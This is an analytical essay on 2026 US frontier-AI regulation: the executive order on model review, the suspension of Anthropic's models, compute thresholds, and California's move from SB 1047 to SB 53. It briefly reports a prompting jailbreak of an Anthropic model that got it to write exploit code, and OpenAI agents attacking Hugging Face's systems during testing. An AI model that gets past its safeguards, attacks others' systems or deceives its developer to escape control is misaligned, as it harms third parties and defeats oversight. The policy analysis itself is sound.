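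This resembles the claimed pattern on a small scale, with a proposal, resistance and a compromise figure, all in under two weeks. But the resistance Mitchell describes came from people the president already listened to. That is ordinary lobbying, whereas condition (b) requires something new. BGR Group counts only one other notable change, the addition of the Commerce Secretary to the officials the agencies must consult. If that count is right, the draft already disclaimed licensing, and the opponents won a shorter wait but no change in principle.

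Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the scheme. They were to develop classified tests of how well models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models could offer the government early access and help choose the partners who would get them next. Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

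That promise covers only section 3, the part on frontier models. Section 5 preserves the powers that departments already have by law, so the Commerce Department could still use export law against a model. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company could not sue the government for breaking the promise. Both clauses are standard in executive orders.

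### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave selected cyberdefenders Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June, the US government sent the company a letter ordering it to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the ban included its own foreign employees, and the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

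The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that the most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately "inform" a company by letter that it needs a licence for activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but applying one to all foreigners everywhere was new. Just Security also reports speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply-chain risk in February.

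The letter followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards through prompting. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including much weaker ones and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. On the marginal-risk argument, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, and the government has not published its own evidence, so outsiders can't compare the two.

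Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations, and four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a common industry standard. DW, citing Reuters, reports that Lutnick's letter tied the lifting of controls to commitments by the company. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government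 standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce".

An outside event began this episode, and private bargaining seems to have ended it. Anthropic objected publicly, arguing that applying the same standard to everyone would in effect stop all new releases by frontier developers. But in its statement of 12 June it supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a process set out in law, and complained that this order did not meet that requirement.

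Its later account takes up the third objection of 2023 almost exactly, saying that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic began drafting one. It would score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much skill and effort does it take to use?
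- How easily can someone find it?

The first is the marginal-risk test again. A regulator could use such a scale, but the companies it regulates would have written most of it, a problem critics of regulatory capture warned about in 2023.

### Is voluntary review a licence?

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) argues that licensing has not returned, because the order of 2 June only encourages developers to share models early. The export controls also came from a different law, covered one company's models after release, and lasted eighteen days.

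The Internet Governance Project disagrees, writing that the Commerce Department "did exactly what the EO promised not to do". That goes too far given the wording of section 3(c), but its argument that the review is voluntary in name only does not depend on the wording. No leading developer can risk offending the government, and business customers may refuse to buy a model that has not cleared review. The tests are classified, and developers cannot appeal the results. In *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026), a note to clients, the law firm Taft likewise expects that taking part may become an industry norm.

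Unlike the order of 2 June, the letter of 12 June created licensing in the strict sense for two models, because Anthropic could not serve Americans without also serving foreigners. Whether the whole scheme is now a form of licensing depends on how officials would treat a developer that declined review and released a covered model anyway. The scheme is voluntary if they would leave the developer alone, but not if they would send it a letter like Anthropic's. After June no sensible company would want to test this, so the scheme may work as licensing even if officials never refuse a licence.

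Secrecy makes the question harder to answer. On 4 August, Senator Gillibrand's office announced a letter from five Democratic senators about the government's unpredictable treatment of models from Anthropic and OpenAI (*Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). According to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, more than two dozen advocates from left and right then asked the White House to release its framework for the reviews, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it. In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Voluntary schemes seldom need such deadlines, which suggests that this one may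 not be voluntary in practice.

### From letters to bills

In July an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face's computers during testing. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill, announced on 23 July, that would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models. Three days later 1,324 employees of AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They feared that AI development might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

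The letter's signatories did not ask for licensing. They argued that no company will slow down while its competitors continue, so the ability to slow down has to be collective. The Internet Governance Project calls this incoherent, because a collective slowdown would need China's cooperation and Anthropic wants to deny China advanced chips. That is a tension in Anthropic's position, but the criticism applies less to the signatories, who were individuals from several companies. Rival states have also negotiated limits on weapons while restricting trade with each other.

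By September senators were discussing whether to let the government block the release of AI models. John Thune, the majority leader, was negotiating with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a "duty of care", which would require developers of the most capable models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and that the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Unlike the licence that Altman proposed in 2023, this would let a developer release its model unless the government objected, and the developer would then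 have to go to court to contest the decision.

LaCasse cites people familiar with the talks who said the main prompt was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving models might end in human extinction. In the same week, OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory federal safety rules, even if international standards meant slower progress. Sixteen months earlier, its chief executive had called prior approval disastrous. OpenAI had not asked for licences again, but it had moved much closer to its earlier position.

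Most of the organising that autumn favoured regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and groups as different as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September, asking for mandatory independent audits and for binding standards set by the government, not the companies. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders proposed permanently banning artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and creating a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Six days later Cruz and Klobuchar said their talks were at a standstill. Everett and Gold (2026),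 in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quote Cruz as "frustrated" that the parties still had no agreement.

Judging by the dates, events did far more than any change in the opposition's strength to put licensing back on the agenda. The industry was better funded and better organised in 2026 than in 2025, and licensing advanced anyway. But an alarming event doesn't always have this effect. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its models to automate much of a spying campaign, and the next month Trump signed an order aimed at state AI laws. The events of 2026 didn't determine the remedy either. Within ten weeks of the Hugging Face attack, politicians had responded with a kill switch, a duty of care and a total ban. Some of the proposals were older than the attack, as Kingdon's theory would lead us to expect. A kill switch had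 been part of SB 1047, and pre-release testing had been in Blumenthal and Hawley's framework since 2023.

On 3 December, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the fullest version of licensing, the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. The revised FRONTIER Act would also create a power to block dangerous models, but it would set no binding federal safety standards. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is longer than Executive Order 14110 lasted. To become law, any of the three would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote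 in both houses.

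## How did compute thresholds survive their critics?

Any law on frontier models has to define which models it covers, whether or not it requires a licence. American drafters keep using the same definition, more than 10^26 FLOPs of training computation. Biden's executive order introduced that number. After Trump revoked the order, California and New York wrote the number into law, and the main House bill uses it too. By then critics had argued, mostly correctly, that training computation is a poor measure of danger.

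### Why count operations?

Lawmakers would like to regulate models by how dangerous they are, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training computation is the best available substitute. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. A developer can estimate the amount before training starts, and a cloud company can confirm it without seeing the developer's data or methods. Computation also costs money, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies without the law having to define them.

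For a language model, the usual estimate is:

training FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much again, which makes six operations. Meta's Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, is convenient for the arithmetic because Meta published both figures. The largest version has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

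6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, gives the same figure, which is almost four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the American one.

That much computation is hard to hide from whoever owns the machines. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the time, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, training Llama 3.1 would have taken 10,000 chips twenty weeks, and longer in practice because chips don't run at full speed for long.

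Drafters also have to decide which computation counts. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually adds about 1%. The EU's text suggests also counting fine-tuning and the computation used to generate artificial training data. The American state laws also count fine-tuning, along with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. A broader count looks wiser now, because newer models get much more reinforcement learning than those of 2024.

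### Where the laws drew the line

New York appears twice in the table because it rewrote its law before the law took effect. The legislature passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act*, or RAISE Act, in June 2025 (New York State Senate, 2025). The replacement text, printed in January (New York State Senate, 2026), became law in March. The federal draft of June 2026 is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In July they turned its section on frontier models into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

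| Text | Training computation above | Cost, revenue or spending test | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | None | In force |
| SB 1047, California (2024) | 10^26, or 3 × 10^25 spent on fine-tuning such a model | Computing cost over $100m, or $10m for the fine-tuning | Vetoed |
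| SB 53, California (2025) | 10^26 | Revenue over $500m a year for the heavier duties | In force |
| RAISE Act, as first passed (2025) | 10^26, or any model distilled from one above that line | Computing cost over $100m, or $5m for the distilled model | Replaced |
| RAISE Act, as amended (2026) | 10^26 | Revenue over $500m a year for the heavier duties | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft (June 2026) | 10^26 | Revenue over $50m a year to count as a frontier developer, and over $500m for the heavier duties | Became the FRONTIER Act |
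| FRONTIER Act, as introduced (July 2026) | 10^26 | Over three years, revenue above $50m and AI spending of at least $1bn for the heavier duties, or $5bn and $10bn for the heaviest | Not passed |

### What the critics objected to

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, makes the fullest case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She points out that a large model isn't necessarily a capable one. On a public leaderboard, the best score among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years, and a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters easily beat Falcon, which has 180 billion.

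Some of this evidence is about parameter counts, but training computation also depends on the number of tokens. By the formula above, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses 7.2 × 10^23 FLOPs, while one with 176 billion parameters trained on half a trillion tokens uses 5.3 × 10^23. A small model can therefore take more computation to train than a large one, so some of Hooker's comparisons may be weaker objections to thresholds than they look.

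Her other examples are harder to answer. A compute threshold applies equally to two models trained with the same amount of computation, even if only one has had safety training. Biden's order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and a protein model called xTrimoPGLM soon used six times that much without posing any clear new danger. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data.

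Fixed thresholds also become outdated as training methods improve. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two thirds every year. In three years, developers could use about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOPs to match a model that takes 10^26 today, which would put the new model below even the European threshold.

Distillation is a much faster way to get below the threshold. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm's note, points out that a distilled model can be nearly as capable as the original and still stay below 10^25 FLOP. Developers can also fine-tune somebody else's model, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the cost of that at typically less than 1% of the original training.

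A model can also improve its answers with computation at use, by reasoning at length first or by writing many answers and keeping the best. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can have the same effect as 5 to 20 times the training computation. A model trained with 10^25 FLOPs might then perform like one trained with anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The state laws count fine-tuning, which produces some of that gain, but not longer reasoning by a finished model. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing regimes and found that all of them count training computation and none attaches a duty to computation at use.

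*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends that any measure of performance include the computation used to run a model. That would be more accurate, but a developer can't know before release how much computation its customers will use, so the law would no longer provide the early certainty that made thresholds attractive.

Hooker also complains that neither Washington nor Brussels explained why it chose its number, 10^26 in the US and 10^25 in the EU. When she wrote, in July 2024, no deployed model had reached the American threshold. She quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the former Biden adviser, on the "signaling power" of the order's numbers, and she thinks those numbers probably influenced the European debate.

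*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) takes the criticism further, arguing that each extra unit of computation improves a model less than the one before, so developers with modest budgets may end up close to the frontier. If that is right, limits on total computation can't keep powerful AI in a few hands, and governments would need much more capacity to monitor it or some other way to limit access.

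### The reply that a threshold is a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept much of this and call training computation an "imperfect proxy for risk". They defend the threshold as an initial filter that identifies models deserving a closer look, with tests then determining what the developer must do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly advises governments to use computation to identify models of concern, but never to decide whether a risk is acceptable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what people can measure.

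This is a good reply to the complaint that some large models are harmless. If the filter flags a harmless model, its developer writes a report or runs some tests, and little is lost. The reply is much weaker when a dangerous model falls below the threshold, because the model isn't tested and nobody finds the mistake. Better algorithms, distillation and computation during use all produce this second kind of error. DeepSeek's R1, for example, is missing from Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25.

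Heim and Koessler answer that algorithms improve gradually, which gives regulators time to adjust, and that other laws cover some dangerous small models. The first argument is reasonable for algorithms but weaker for distillation, which a developer can do in one step.

Fixed compute thresholds probably survived because the alternatives were harder to use. Hooker proposed a moving threshold that would cover the top 5% to 10% of each year's models, ranked on an index of several measures. It would adapt as the field changed, and governments already use relative measures, such as the EU's poverty line. But a developer couldn't know before training whether its model would qualify, because that would depend on what its rivals released.

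California's SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell early that the law covers them, whether the definitions are simple, and whether outsiders can check them. Hooker's index would do badly on the first two criteria, and probably on the third.

Trump's June 2026 order already relies on classified hacking tests instead of compute thresholds. These tests measure the danger more directly, but developers can't predict the results.

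### What changed in the drafting

The European Union built several safeguards into its Act from the start. A developer whose model passes 10^25 can argue that the presumption of systemic risk should not apply to it. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as risky based on its capabilities or number of users, and it can change the threshold. Lawmakers agreed on these safeguards before Hooker published her paper, so they weren't responding to it, though similar doubts were circulating during the 2023 negotiations.

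American drafters mostly added financial tests, which answer a different complaint, that thresholds would eventually catch small companies. Revenue is an odd guide to danger, since a laboratory with billions from investors and nothing to sell could train an enormous model and still escape the heavier duties in California and New York. The FRONTIER Act moves towards a test based on spending. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) quotes a cosponsor, Scott Franklin, as saying that this focuses the bill on a handful of companies and spares smaller innovators. The change brings the bill closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea of regulating large developers as companies. But a company must also have earned more than $50 million, so the laboratory with nothing to sell would still escape such duties.

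New York dropped its distillation clause when it amended the RAISE Act. The first version covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million, which was the most direct answer in any of these texts to the distillation objection. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the new test for large developers is identical to California's, and that the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

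Several laws and bills now provide for updating the threshold, but they differ in who can change it and how. SB 53 requires yearly recommendations, the first due by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can act on them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the threshold would be reviewed at least every two years, and a Commerce Department official could then raise it by regulation but not lower it.

That restriction favours the developers. Heim and Koessler give reasons for moving a threshold in either direction. Better algorithms make smaller training runs more dangerous, which is a reason to lower it. The reasons to raise it are that cheaper computation brings less wealthy developers within range and that better understanding may show that covered models are safe. The bill requires the official to take advances in algorithms into account but gives no power to lower the threshold, which is the change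 those advances would most obviously call for.

### How many models cross the lines?

Nobody seems to have published a full count of models above the thresholds for late 2026. Epoch AI's list, whose newest entries date from mid-2025, has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch could not rule out another 22. Only two of the 33 have a specific estimate above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, which is much less certain. Several others, including OpenAI's o3, have no estimate.

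Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (plausible range 10 to 80) and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. If these projections, the best current guide, are roughly right, the 10^26 threshold covered no deployed model in July 2024 but now covers dozens, and regulators may struggle to examine them all unless they raise it.

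The number of companies should grow more slowly than the number of models. Twelve developers made the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, and 19 of those came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Most duties apply to the developer rather than to each model, so counting models exaggerates how far the rules have spread.

The list also shows how hard it is for outsiders to check who is covered. Many companies no longer publish parameter or token counts, so Epoch AI estimates some models' computation from their test scores. When it tried this method on models with known figures, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model that took 6 × 10^25 FLOPs to train could easily appear to have crossed the American line. Heim and Koessler are right that a cloud company could verify the number, but the public usually can't.

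### Repair or settlement?

Most of these changes look like drafting repairs. They fail condition (b) of the yardstick because the people who attacked thresholds themselves were mainly researchers writing papers, while the organised campaigns opposed whole bills. They do little better on condition (c), because Heim and Koessler had already recommended updating the number and combining it with other measures, so the defenders gave up nothing by accepting either change. The clearest bargain is New York's, where the governor negotiated the amendment with lawmakers who had already passed a stricter bill, but the critics' best fix was lost there.

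The 10^26 figure seems to have lasted partly through copying. Newsom criticised the threshold when he vetoed SB 1047, but a year later he signed SB 53, which uses it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June 2026 draft closely followed the California and New York laws and an Illinois bill. Copying is practical because companies would rather learn one definition than four. SB 53 also directs the Department of Technology to align with any federal definition that fits the law's purpose.

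Light duties also helped the thresholds survive. Biden's order and SB 53 mostly required developers to file reports and publish documents, so an inaccurate threshold did little damage. The FRONTIER Act would attach heavier consequences to the same threshold. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary could suspend work on a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Since the bill defines a frontier model by its training computation, that power would not reach an equally dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOPs.

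## How did California get from a vetoed bill to a signed one?

Two years before the FRONTIER Act, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which put heavy duties on the same kind of developer. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and its author, Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, returned with the narrower SB 53. Of all the disputes over AI rules, this one comes closest to the backlash-and-compromise pattern. But it fits the pattern only if opposition to the first bill helped produce the second, and the order of events alone doesn't establish that.

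### What SB 1047 asked of developers

Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) summarised an early version as putting duties on developers of powerful models and on the companies that supplied their computing power, with a new state body to oversee them and a public computing cluster. By the end of August, the bill would have required developers to:

- publish a safety protocol, with sensitive parts blacked out, and follow it
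- be able to shut down every copy of a model under their control
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours
- withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

Liability was the most disputed part of the vetoed bill. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have let the attorney general hold developers liable for harm or for imminent threats to public safety. The penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, a first penalty could have been $10 million.

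Supporters argued that victims can already sue careless companies under ordinary negligence law, so the bill mainly gave the state a clear standard to enforce. Opponents replied that fear of lawsuits would discourage open release, since nobody can control weights once they are published. Both arguments have some force, though the bill's shutdown duty covered only the copies a developer controlled.

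### The summer of 2024

The bill met almost no resistance in its early votes. LegiScan's *Votes* records that the Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May, with seven senators absent, and that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved it 8–0 in June. The committee's analysis (2024) opened with a letter in which current and former employees of frontier AI companies warned of risks as severe as human extinction.

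Over the summer Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill, and the start-up investor Y Combinator organised a letter from founders opposing it. On 15 August the Assembly's appropriations committee weakened the bill. It replaced a proposed regulatory agency with a smaller Board of Frontier Models, removed criminal penalties for lying to the state, and restricted the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent a catastrophe, rather than give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause one. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes in July.

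The same day, eight Democratic members of Congress from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. They thought it dealt with speculative dangers that nobody could yet measure, threatened open-source development and covered matters that belonged to the federal government. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, calls their intervention unusual. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, came out against the bill the next day. This new, organised opposition to a specific text satisfies condition (b) of the yardstick.

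The Assembly probably passed SB 1047 by 48–16 on 28 August. A copy of Wikipedia's article, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, gives that count, and the roll call on FastDemocracy's page for the bill also has 48 members in favour. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gives 41–9, which was probably the tally when the bill reached the 41 votes it needed in the 80-seat Assembly. Members can add their votes once the result is clear.

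The Senate then had to approve the Assembly's changes, and did so 30–9, according to the Wikipedia article. In May, when the bill was stricter, only one senator had voted against it.

The bill Newsom vetoed was already a compromise between the two sides, because its author had softened it in August in response to critics.

### The governor's reasons

In his message of 29 September, Newsom objected that the bill regulated only the largest models. He also wrote that it took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI was heading. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, accepted that the state might have to act alone, and called for severe and enforceable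 consequences for bad actors.

The objections in Newsom's veto message can't explain why he signed SB 53, which also ignores the setting in which people use a model. The bill's lighter duties and the support of experts he had chosen himself probably mattered more. The fierce lobbying presumably mattered too, though a governor wouldn't admit that in a veto message.

The veto was effectively final. An override needs two thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly, and SB 1047 had won 48. California's legislature has not overridden a governor since about 1980. The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, promised in a joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), to keep working on AI safety laws, but they now needed a bill that Newsom would sign.

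### From the working group to SB 53

Along with the veto, Newsom announced a group of experts who would "help California develop workable guardrails", TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports. The group's best-known member was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly criticised SB 1047 that August. She led the group with Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment and a former justice of the state's supreme court.

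The group published its final report in June 2025. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and that outsiders be able to check what they disclose. It also favoured legal protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting serious incidents. It did not endorse or oppose any particular bill.

SB 53 was already under way by then, but it was a much smaller bill that mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster, two ideas from SB 1047. Wiener had introduced it on 7 January 2025, and the Senate had passed it on 28 May, according to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models*. On 9 July, about three weeks after the report came out, Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced new duties for the largest companies and credited the group's recommendations. MultiState's *California's New AI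 Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report "perhaps gave the green light". The dates make that convincing, because the bill grew only after the governor's experts had recommended much of what Wiener added.

The July version would also have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in September. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to industry lobbying. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) adds that late amendments reduced the number of people the whistleblower rules protect. The group had recommended both disclosure and outside checks, and the final bill adopted mostly disclosure.

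On 13 September the Senate approved the Assembly's changes to SB 53 by 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. SB 1047 had passed the same stage by 30–9. The comparison is rough because an election had changed some of the senators in between, but the milder bill seems to have won over few of SB 1047's opponents in the legislature. The governor, however, signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047.

### The two bills compared

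| Subject | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, final text |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down copies it controls | No such duty |
| Audits | Yearly, by an independent auditor, from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury |
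| Whistleblowers | Employees, and some contractors and advisers | Employees who work on serious safety risks |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training computing cost, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |
| Reports on new models | No separate public report | A public report with each new frontier model |
| Computing companies | Must check customers who buy enough power to train a covered model | No duties |

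SB 53 kept SB 1047's incident reporting and whistleblower protections but weakened them. It added public reports on new models, summaries sent to the state about the risks from models that companies use internally, and a channel for the public to report incidents. It also lets developers meet its reporting duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard, if the state recognises one.

This satisfies condition (c). Safety groups won a legal requirement that companies publish a safety plan and follow it, which much of the industry had resisted for two years. Companies avoided audits, the shutdown requirement and the penalties tied to training costs, and gained a route to a single federal standard. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom called the bill a blueprint for other states when he signed it.

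### Who moved?

Anthropic was the most consistent of the large developers. In July 2024 it would not support SB 1047 unless the legislature amended it. After the August amendments, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It endorsed SB 53 outright on 8 September 2025, five days before the final vote. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so the law required little beyond its existing practice while holding its competitors to a similar standard.

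OpenAI opposed SB 1047, telling Wiener that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should set the rules on AI's national-security risks. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or European arrangements as complying with California's rules. OpenAI didn't endorse SB 53, but after Newsom signed it, the company praised the bill's path towards alignment with federal rules.

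Meta had argued that SB 1047 would discourage open release. In August 2025 it announced its own super PAC to support California candidates who favoured lighter regulation. A month later it called SB 53 a positive step. Meta may have meant this, but it had already lost the argument over the law and gave up nothing by praising it.

The safety groups gave up the most in the text. Encode, formerly Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills, and the second dropped the first's audits, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing dangerous models. Keeping them would probably have led to another veto. The groups gained a great deal compared with previous law, but lost most of the provisions in the 2024 bill that would have forced developers to change their behaviour.

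### Is New York a second case?

New York legislators first passed the RAISE Act before SB 53 became a transparency law. The version they passed, like SB 1047, barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to replace most of its text.

The replacement dropped the ban on release. It kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, the same as in SB 1047, and put a new oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. Hochul presented the result as building on California's framework.

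New York's sequence resembles California's, with a strict bill, industry opposition and then a milder law. But it is weak independent evidence of a pattern, because the first version of the bill borrowed from SB 1047, the last borrowed from SB 53, and largely the same companies lobbied in both states. Once California had reached a compromise, Hochul could propose one based on it.

New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will amend it in the next session, even when the bill has provoked no backlash. The governor's changes may therefore owe more to this custom than to the campaign against the bill, so I would count New York as less than a full second case.

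Illinois's law looks less like a copy. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with California's and New York's because all three cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. But the Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, also requires major frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). California had removed that requirement ten months earlier.

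### What happened when the law met an incident

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026). OpenAI says it learnt of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Pho reports that state officials concluded the incident did not reach SB 53's reporting threshold.

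The reason is how the law defines a critical safety incident. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law limits that term to risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Stealing data from another company falls far below that threshold. A model that deceives its own developer to escape controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

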